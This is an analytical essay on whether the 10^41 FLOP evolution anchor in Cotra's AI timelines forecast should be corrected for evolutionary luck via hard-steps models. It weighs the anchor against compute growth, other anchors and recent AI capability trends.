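The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Our lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our lineage about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Shulman and Bostrom take these cases as evidence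 against any hypothesis that brains like a crow's were exceptionally hard to evolve from the earliest nervous systems.

This evidence can't rule out luck that all these animals share. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. That ancestor's nervous system may also have had a rare feature that later made large brains possible. The animals also share a planet, whose geology or history of asteroid impacts might have been unusually favourable. And an octopus's brain may work in a way that can't be developed into anything like ours, much as a chess program can't be developed into a general problem solver.

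In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possibilities that fit the evidence from animals. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm-like ancestor, there may be a hard step between animals such as chimpanzees or crows and humans, or the ancestor may have had a brain unusually easy to extend. A designer who started with generic neurons would avoid the problem of luck only if human-level intelligence evolves easily. The lack of a second human-level species on Earth doesn't help much in choosing among the three, because a species that develops technology tends to take over the niche and drive its rivals to extinction.

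### The hard-steps model

The timing of our evolution is also evidence. Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce humans, and the planet will probably be habitable for only about another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing suggests we were lucky. If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we would expect to have evolved sooner. It would be a coincidence if the two times were typically similar, because the ageing of stars, which limits how long planets stay habitable, has nothing to do with the speed of evolution. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

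In Carter's model, the delay comes from a few *hard steps*, which are evolutionary transitions so unlikely that their expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all within time T is roughly proportional to T^n. For example, if there are two hard steps, each with an expected wait of 100 billion years, the chance of completing both within 5 billion years is about 0.12%. Doubling the time to 10 billion years nearly quadruples that chance.

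We can learn almost nothing about how hard each hard step was from its timing. The economist Robin Hanson, whose example Shulman and Bostrom quote, imagines people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only from people who succeed. In a typical success, each of the three hardest locks takes between 15 and 20 minutes. A lock with an average time of a million years would take about as long in a successful attempt. The time left over at the end is also, on average, about as long as each hard lock takes.

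*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses this regularity to estimate n, the number of hard steps. If Earth is habitable for 5.4 billion years in total, the average gap should be 5.4 / (n + 1) billion years. The 1.1 billion years that remain imply about 3.9 hard steps, and the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear imply 12.5. The paper's calculations use a middle value of 6 and a plausible range of 3 to 12.

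The figure of 12.5 assumes that the origin of life was a hard step. Several recent papers give reason to doubt this. A formula in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) gives odds of at least 3.8 to 1 in favour of a fast origin if life took 700 million years to appear, and about 13 to 1 if it took 200 million. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) starts from even odds and reaches a probability of over 91% for a fast origin. Researchers still disagree about how strong this evidence is, though *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) shows that two formulas they have used for it are compatible and differ only in what is treated as known beforehand.

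A replay that starts with neurons doesn't have to repeat the origin of life, but the dispute still affects the estimated number of hard steps, which has a large effect on the correction for luck.

### Erdil's correction

Erdil, who made the energy-based estimate of 10^45 FLOP, worried that luck could make any such estimate useless as a bound. His correction uses the number of hard steps and the odds against intelligence evolving on a given planet, both taken from Hanson's work.

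The odds come from an attempt to explain why humans appeared so early. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so if advanced life requires hard steps, most of it should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues propose that some civilisations expand rapidly and will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty planets for latecomers. They assume that our date is typical of when such civilisations arise, and use it to estimate how common these civilisations are. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the middle scenario has one expanding civilisation for every 10^20 planets.

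That may be somewhat pessimistic. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each expanding civilisation will eventually control between 10^5 and 3×10^7 galaxies. Even with a trillion planets per galaxy, that is one expanding civilisation for every 10^17 to 3×10^19 planets. Intelligence would be more common still if some intelligent species never expand.

Using odds of one in 10^20, Erdil's calculation is short:

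1. The chance of success has to rise by 20 orders of magnitude to make success likely.
2. The chance grows as T^n, so the time has to rise by 20/n orders of magnitude.
3. If the number of animals stays the same, the computation rises by the same factor as the time.

| Number of equally hard steps | Extra orders of magnitude | Cotra's total after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 FLOP |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2×10^44 FLOP |
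| 3 | 6.7 | 5×10^47 FLOP |
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 FLOP |

The rule is approximate because the growth slows as success becomes likely, but for six equally hard steps it gives 3.3 orders of magnitude, close to the exact figure of 3.6. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil concludes that the correction is up to 6 orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's total to at most 10^47 FLOP.

The correction is much smaller than 20 orders of magnitude because extra time on one planet raises the chance of success more than extra planets do. Erdil took this idea from the AI researcher John Schulman, who remarked that running a single computation for longer is far more useful than running many independent computations and picking one. With six hard steps, doubling the number of planets doubles the chance of success, but doubling the time multiplies it by 64. A planet that has passed three steps keeps them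 while it waits for the fourth, whereas a new planet has to start from the first. A simulated planet could stay habitable for thousands of times as long as Earth, though no real planet does. With only one hard step, there is no earlier progress to keep, so extra time is no better than extra planets.

Erdil's rule works only if all the steps are about equally hard. Suppose there are two hard steps, one expected to take 10 times the available time and the other 10^19 times. The chance of completing both is again roughly one in 10^20, so under the rule we would run the simulation for 10 orders of magnitude longer. But getting past the harder step would take about 19 orders of magnitude more time. As the lock example shows, we can't tell from the fossil record whether the steps were equally hard. So for given odds, 20/n is close to the smallest possible correction.

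Extra time does not help with what Hanson and colleagues call "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail on the only attempt. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar dead end. The first nervous system to evolve might fill every available niche, and on most planets it might be a type that can never lead to human-level intelligence. If such dead ends account for 5 of the 20 orders of magnitude, a designer needs 10^5 separate simulations. If six equally hard steps account for the other 15, the total correction is 7.5 orders of magnitude, more than twice the figure in the table. A designer who could recognise dead ends early would avoid much of this extra compute, but would need to know what a promising nervous system looks like.

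### Whether the change from ape to human was too quick

Erdil also considered an argument that would remove the correction. If hard steps tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart, a change that took only a few million years probably wasn't a hard step. The abilities that matter most for general intelligence may all have appeared within the past 10 million years, in which case evolution needed no unusual luck to produce them.

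The calculation seems to support this. With six hard steps in 5.4 billion years, the chance that a given step took no longer than the 7.5 million years since our split from chimpanzees is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom say more cautiously that at most one hard step has probably happened since the split. One such step is still possible, and it could have been arbitrarily hard.

A bigger problem is that a change can happen quickly after a long wait. The calculation applies only if human intelligence first became possible when our ancestors split from chimpanzees. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. On that view, an unlikely combination of traits arose after a wait of about 500 million years, which is an ordinary gap between hard steps.

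Even if the argument is right, it rules out a hard step only in the last stage. It would apply to the lineage-only recount, which begins with an ape's brain, but Cotra's total begins with the first neurons, about 600 million years ago. Suppose there were six hard steps in the 4.3 billion habitable years before humans, and the emergence of humans wasn't one of them. The model places the steps at random over those 4.3 billion years, so the chance that at least one fell within the last 600 million is about 60%. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes a hard step in the middle of those 600 million years less likely, but not one near the beginning, when the common ancestor's nervous system evolved.

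### The case against hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may have been no hard steps. They compared eight published lists of candidate steps, all of which include the origin of life and the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. Complex cells, multicellular animals and oxygen-releasing photosynthesis are also common choices. One reason to think these steps were hard is that each seems to have happened only once.

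Mills and colleagues suggest that a transition might also seem to have happened only once because other lineages may have made it and then died out without leaving recognisable traces. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, in the ancestors of plants and algae. Then they found that a group of amoebae had done so separately, roughly 100 million years ago. Only three species of these amoebae are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoebae had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

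Alternatively, the first lineage to make a transition may prevent others from repeating it, by taking the available niche or changing the environment. Mills and colleagues think this could apply to humans, who may have driven Neanderthals to extinction. But Neanderthals inherited much of their intelligence from a recent ancestor they shared with us, so they are poor evidence that an ape or a crow could easily have made the same transition.

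The reassessment also offers a different explanation for our late arrival. Carter could think of no reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed if it evolves easily, but geologists can point to the slow build-up of oxygen. People need at least half of today's level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or about 9% of Earth's history. If the build-up was predictable, planets like Earth may regularly produce intelligence at about this age, and a replay of evolution would need no correction for luck.

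Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Oxygen also doesn't explain the last 400 million years, when most of the brain evolution that matters to a compute estimate happened. Still, their criticism has weakened the case for Erdil's inputs. According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the criticism has reduced the impact of Hanson's model, which depends on hard steps.

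Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays, but keeps hard steps in the model. In the original model, the last of n hard steps should on average happen after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the planet's habitable life. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through, which fits four steps. Watson adds 1.5 billion years during which the next step could not happen because the planet was still responding to earlier ones. With this delay, the best fit falls to between two and three steps. Watson's preferred candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and the emergence of humans.

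For fixed odds, fewer hard steps make the correction larger. With odds of one in 10^20, three equally hard steps require 6.7 extra orders of magnitude and two require 10, both more than Erdil's maximum of 6. In Watson's version, a replay from the first neurons would have to repeat only one hard step, the emergence of humans. The size of the correction would then depend entirely on how hard that step was, which we can't infer from its timing.

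Telescopes may eventually help settle whether there were hard steps. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life, while Watson expects astronomers to find almost none. But finding that such atmospheres are common would mainly show that photosynthesis isn't a hard step. We still wouldn't know how often animals with neurons evolve human-level intelligence.

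The correction for a replay from the first neurons could therefore be zero, a few, or more than 20 orders of magnitude. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) found that the expected waiting times for major transitions probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Its model starts with very broad assumptions about those times, and the fossil record can do little to rule out the longest ones.

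The central estimate needs the same correction as the replay cost, because it assumes that developers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection. The soft ceiling is less affected, because developers can copy what a hard step produced without repeating the search for it. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats the genetic code and symbolic language as two of evolution's great bottlenecks. AI developers don't need a genetic code, and their models learn language from text that people have written. But if the unlikely step was some feature of the brain that nobody yet understands, developers would have to find it themselves, and 10^41 FLOP might not be enough even if their methods were as efficient as selection.

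## How much weight the figure deserves in a forecast

The correction for luck could add between zero and more than 20 orders of magnitude to evolution's total. Even errors that large would hardly have moved the median of Cotra's forecast, because the evolution anchor was one of six hypotheses and had only 10% of the weight.

### The other five anchors

Three of the other anchors start from neural networks. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times her figure for the human brain, and would have about 3×10^14 parameters. She was least sure about the *horizon length*, which is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. For predicting the next word the horizon is about a second. For learning a profession it might be months or years. Each training example takes one horizon's worth of computation,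 so the medium-horizon anchor comes out at roughly:

10^16 FLOP per second × 32,000 seconds (about 9 hours) × 10^14 examples = 3×10^34 FLOP

The short-horizon anchor replaces the nine hours with about half a minute, and the long-horizon anchor with about a year.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, which would need far fewer examples. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs while growing up. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because 2020 models needed much more experience than a person does to learn. She then raised the result from 10^27 to about 10^28 FLOP, reasoning that if 10^24 or 10^25 were enough, some company would already have spent the money.

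| Hypothesis | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | No estimate | 10% |

The three anchors with the lowest compute estimates have 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the running total to 65%. The median of the combined forecast is therefore around the medium-horizon figure. If Cotra had dropped the evolution anchor and shared its 10% among the other anchors, the two running totals would have been 39% and 72%. If she had doubled its weight, they would have been 31% and 58%. In both cases, the median would stay in about the same place.

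With these weights, Cotra's model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, according to her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

The evolution anchor matters more at the late end of the forecast. About half of its probability curve lies above 10^41 FLOP. Cotra also set aside 10% for requirements beyond every anchor, so she gave at least 15% to requirements above 10^41 FLOP. For that 10%, she assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century.

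### Yudkowsky against Karnofsky

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that forecasters should discard all six anchors. He had seen an evolution-based estimate around 2006 and dismissed it as absurdly large. He thought such estimates appealed to people mainly because they could produce numbers about AI without having any idea how to build it. He expected the first general AI to use computation in a way nobody could yet describe, so he thought estimates of how many parameters and examples it would need were based on the wrong kind of system.

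He also denied that the anchors give even a soft upper bound, because such a bound assumes that the method works at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3, trained with the techniques of the time, would level off not far above GPT-3. He pointed out that Cotra's median was exactly 30 years away, which fits Platt's law, an old joke among forecasters that every prediction puts strong AI 30 years in the future.

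Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions that Cotra hadn't made. He argued that a route to AI that needed less compute would only make AI arrive sooner, so the bound would still hold. He thought something not too different from GPT would be a strong contender if developers had enough compute and a few more decades to improve their methods. In response to Platt's law, he said that his own median was 40 years away and that some people who used the same report had medians of 15 years or less.

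He also conceded that the report gives no positive reason to change their minds to people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology. The evolution anchor sets only a ceiling on the compute needed, so it is an argument against expecting AI to take centuries but not against expecting it in five years.

Five years later, neither of them looks entirely right. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander finds that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra had bet. The levelling-off Yudkowsky predicted hasn't happened either. Anthropic's models have kept getting better at predicting text since the first Claude in 2023, and improved faster in 2026, according to figures in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. This isn't a clean test of his prediction,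 which was about GPT-3's exact design, because developers have changed that design a good deal since then.

Yudkowsky did better on dates. He expected AI before 2050 because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find another approach in the meantime. Alexander thinks the first is happening.

### Readers who gave it less weight, and readers who gave it more

Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI evaluations at Apollo Research, kept Cotra's framework but cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he did so because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. That is a sensible reason, but the calculation above shows that a cut of this size makes little difference to the median.

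Other changes that Hobbhahn made in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* mattered more. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, and he argued that she should have used distributions instead of single values for the rates of progress in algorithms and chip prices. In December 2023 he added a note saying that even the aggressive forecast in his post now looked too slow, and that his median was 2030 or earlier.

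Alexander's retrospective supports him on algorithms. Cotra had started from a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, because a transformative model would be harder to improve than a program with a simple benchmark. Her rate was equivalent to getting about 1.3 times as much out of each FLOP every year. Epoch AI's later data for frontier models gave 3.0 times. Physical training compute also grew 3.6 times a year, so *effective compute*, which combines the two, grew 10.7 times a year. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. (It's a coincidence that this is the same as the measured growth in physical compute.)

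The anchors matter little compared with these growth rates. An error of one order of magnitude in the compute requirement moves the date by 1.8 years at Cotra's rate, and by less than one year at 10.7 times a year. When the forecaster John Crox put Epoch's numbers into an updated version of Tom Davidson's model, the median date for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030, which is more than any plausible change to the weight of the evolution anchor could have moved it.

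Some readers give the evolution anchor far more weight than Cotra did. Sempere notes its small weight in her report, but calls the upper bound "personally important" to him as an outside view. After deciding that the figure left out the compute needed to simulate the environment, he suggested that people who track their forecasts in a spreadsheet and don't much care about this anchor make a change of around 0.1%. He suggested around 10% for people who had adopted Cotra's weights and now thought this anchor should point to a much later date, and more for anyone who relied mainly on the upper bound.

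This seems right, and it explains why people disagree about whether criticism of the figure matters. In a weighted forecast, multiplying 10^41 by a million mostly stretches a tail that was already long. But if someone reasons that evolution needed 10^41 FLOP, that we'll be able to afford this by 2100, and that AI will therefore probably arrive this century, they have given the figure nearly all the weight, so every correction for the environment or for luck applies in full. Karnofsky's two-in-three chance by 2100 rests partly on this kind of reasoning.

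### Replacements for the anchor

Ahuja and Schmidt wrote in 2023 that the biological anchors were less informative than they had been two years earlier, because forecasters could now extrapolate from what AI systems were doing. Several people have tried to keep the idea of a compute requirement without basing it on evolution.

In 2022, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, proposed comparing animals and neural networks by what he calls cumulative optimization power, roughly the total computation that goes into training each of them. For an animal, this means the learning its brain does in one lifetime, so his approach is closer to the lifetime anchor than to the evolution anchor. The two anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude in Cotra's figures. Cannell's approach treats a newborn's brain as given, which is reasonable if people can design good learning systems without repeating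 evolution's search. Recent progress suggests they can, but the comparison itself can't establish it.

Epoch AI's *direct approach* leaves out brains altogether. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published it in 2023, and it works with a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text:

1. Even a perfect predictor would find human text somewhat surprising. An imperfect model is more surprised than that, by some number of bits per word.
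2. A perfect judge who is trying to tell the model's writing from a human's gains evidence at that rate. If the excess is 0.01 bits per word, the judge needs about 660 words to reach odds of 100 to 1.
3. As training compute grows, the excess shrinks in a predictable way, so the judge needs longer and longer samples.
4. At some level of compute, nobody can tell the two apart over the length of, say, a scientific paper. A model that good could presumably write the paper.

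The method also allows for human judges being imperfect. Its result is an upper bound, since a model can be useful long before its writing is indistinguishable from a person's.

An estimate based on loss is much firmer than one based on a count of nematodes, because developers can measure loss. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. That stage can have a large effect. 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's data that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them and scored only 137. An estimate of the compute needed for general intelligence could therefore be much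 too high if it is based on loss falling to a certain level.

The most direct substitute extrapolates performance without using compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. (It is unrelated to Cotra's horizon length, which concerns how long training examples have to be.) Epoch AI also project a combined capability score, and use training compute data to work out how much of the improvement came from bigger runs and how much from better software.

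Extrapolations of benchmark scores have their own weakness, since nobody knows which score would mean transformative AI. But they can be checked against new evidence every few months, whereas the evolution-based estimate depends on quantities that new AI results don't affect, such as the number of worms in the Cambrian.

### The distance to 10^41

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Evolution's total is 2×10^14 times as large, a gap of 14.3 orders of magnitude. The number of years needed to close the gap is 14.3 divided by the yearly growth in training compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

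The two growth rates in Alexander's retrospective are 3.6 and 10.7 times a year. Epoch AI's own estimate for frontier language models is about 5 times a year since 2020. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The compute used in a single training run can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, but not for decades.

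| Yearly growth | What grows at this rate | Years to close the gap | Year reached, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | New AI computing capacity | 35.9 | 2062 |
| 3.6 times | Physical training compute, in the retrospective | 25.7 | 2052 |
| 5 times | Frontier training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate | 20.5 | 2047 |
| 10.7 times | Effective compute | 13.9 | 2040 |

The last row needs a correction because Cotra's requirements assume 2020 algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency has since grown 3.0 times a year for six years, so one FLOP today does as much as about 700 did in 2020. A run as large as Grok 4's, with today's methods, is therefore equivalent to about 4×10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which shortens the wait from 13.9 years to about 11.

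Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress keeps the requirement from falling below 10^36 FLOP. Developers would reach that limit by about 2031. After that, they could meet the requirement only by using more physical compute, which would reach 10^36 FLOP in about 2043 if it grew by a factor of 3.6 a year.

None of these dates is much use as a prediction. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses about 1.1 gigawatts. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so the whole site would need about 4.5 trillion years at full speed to perform 10^41 FLOP. It would use about 40,000 times the energy the Earth receives in a year. Chips as efficient as the human brain would still use about 500 times that yearly energy.

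With present chips, even Cotra's reduced figure of 10^36 FLOP would take more than 2,000 times as much energy as humanity uses in a year. So the claim that evolution's total will become affordable this century depends on much better hardware, and probably on larger improvements in algorithms than Cotra allowed for. Extending a growth rate for 25 years hides how much progress is needed.

Effective compute is also less reliable over such distances because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a new design saves only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but is worth four times the compute at 10^25. Davidson thinks this matters little for companies that measure their progress every few months. It matters more for a comparison with 10^41 FLOP. Nobody has run the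 algorithms of 2020 at anything like that size, so we don't know how much compute today's algorithms would need to match them.

### What developers have done with 10^26

AI has meanwhile improved enormously with training compute far below the ceiling. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. He said these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to 机器之心, Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

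The word "most" allows for larger runs. Vladimir Nesov estimates the size of training runs from public information. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he guesses that Anthropic's largest released models took about 3×10^26 FLOP and that its next one might take 1.5×10^27. If he is right about the next one, the gap to evolution's total will shrink by half an order of magnitude, which is less than a year's growth in training compute.

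Developers also use compute beyond a single training run. Kaplan says they use so much of it for experiments and for generating training data that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A fair comparison with evolution should count this compute too, because evolution's total includes every failed lineage. But even if the largest data centre in Epoch AI's data ran at full capacity for a year on AI development alone, it would perform about 2×10^28 FLOP, still almost 13 orders of magnitude below the evolution-based figure.

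The models' abilities with this compute have changed very quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions an earlier METR finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. METR had nearly run out of tasks long enough to test it.

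In 2020 Cotra thought her framework implied that models were somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. She also took seriously the idea that tasks lasting hours or days might need training examples just as long, so she gave the most weight to the medium-horizon anchor, at 3×10^34 FLOP. Models now do many such tasks after training runs of roughly 10^29 FLOP in her terms, five orders of magnitude less than the medium-horizon figure and about twelve less than the evolution anchor.

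Alexander thinks METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes and this hasn't transformed the world. But he confuses the length of the tasks with the length of the training examples. The anchor assumes that skills learned from short examples carry over to long tasks, so a model that can do a day's programming after training with comparatively little compute is, if anything, evidence for it.

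Cotra gives 80% to the five lower-compute anchors combined, 10% to the evolution anchor and 10% to none of the six being right. If the record since 2020 is five times as likely when one of the lower-compute anchors is right as it is otherwise, those weights become about 95%, 2.4% and 2.4%. The factor of five is only a guess, but it gives the evolution anchor a weight close to Hobbhahn's 3%.

I wouldn't use a much larger factor, because the evolution anchor was always meant to cover the possibility that some crucial ability is missing. Cotra's example was learning new skills efficiently, and today's models still need far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. A 27-hour time horizon, reached with far less compute than the anchor's upper bound, doesn't prove that developers can train the remaining abilities with little compute or that the bound is wrong.

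The 10^41 FLOP figure is no longer useful for predicting dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, updated its forecasts in November 2026. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Someone who doubts these forecasts can question that estimate, or the trend in time horizons, but knowing that 10^41 FLOP would be enough doesn't help. Even on the fastest row of the table, developers would need more than a decade to reach that much compute.

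The figure could regain some importance if progress stalled, depending on the cause. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky lists reasons why transformative AI could take much longer than the anchors imply: developers may not be able to get the data and environments for some crucial tasks, or trial and error may not be able to teach those tasks, however much of it they use. More compute wouldn't solve either problem, so if one of them were the cause, the probability should move to the last row of Cotra's table. The evolution anchor would gain weight only if developers had the right environments and models kept improving as runs grew, but very slowly.
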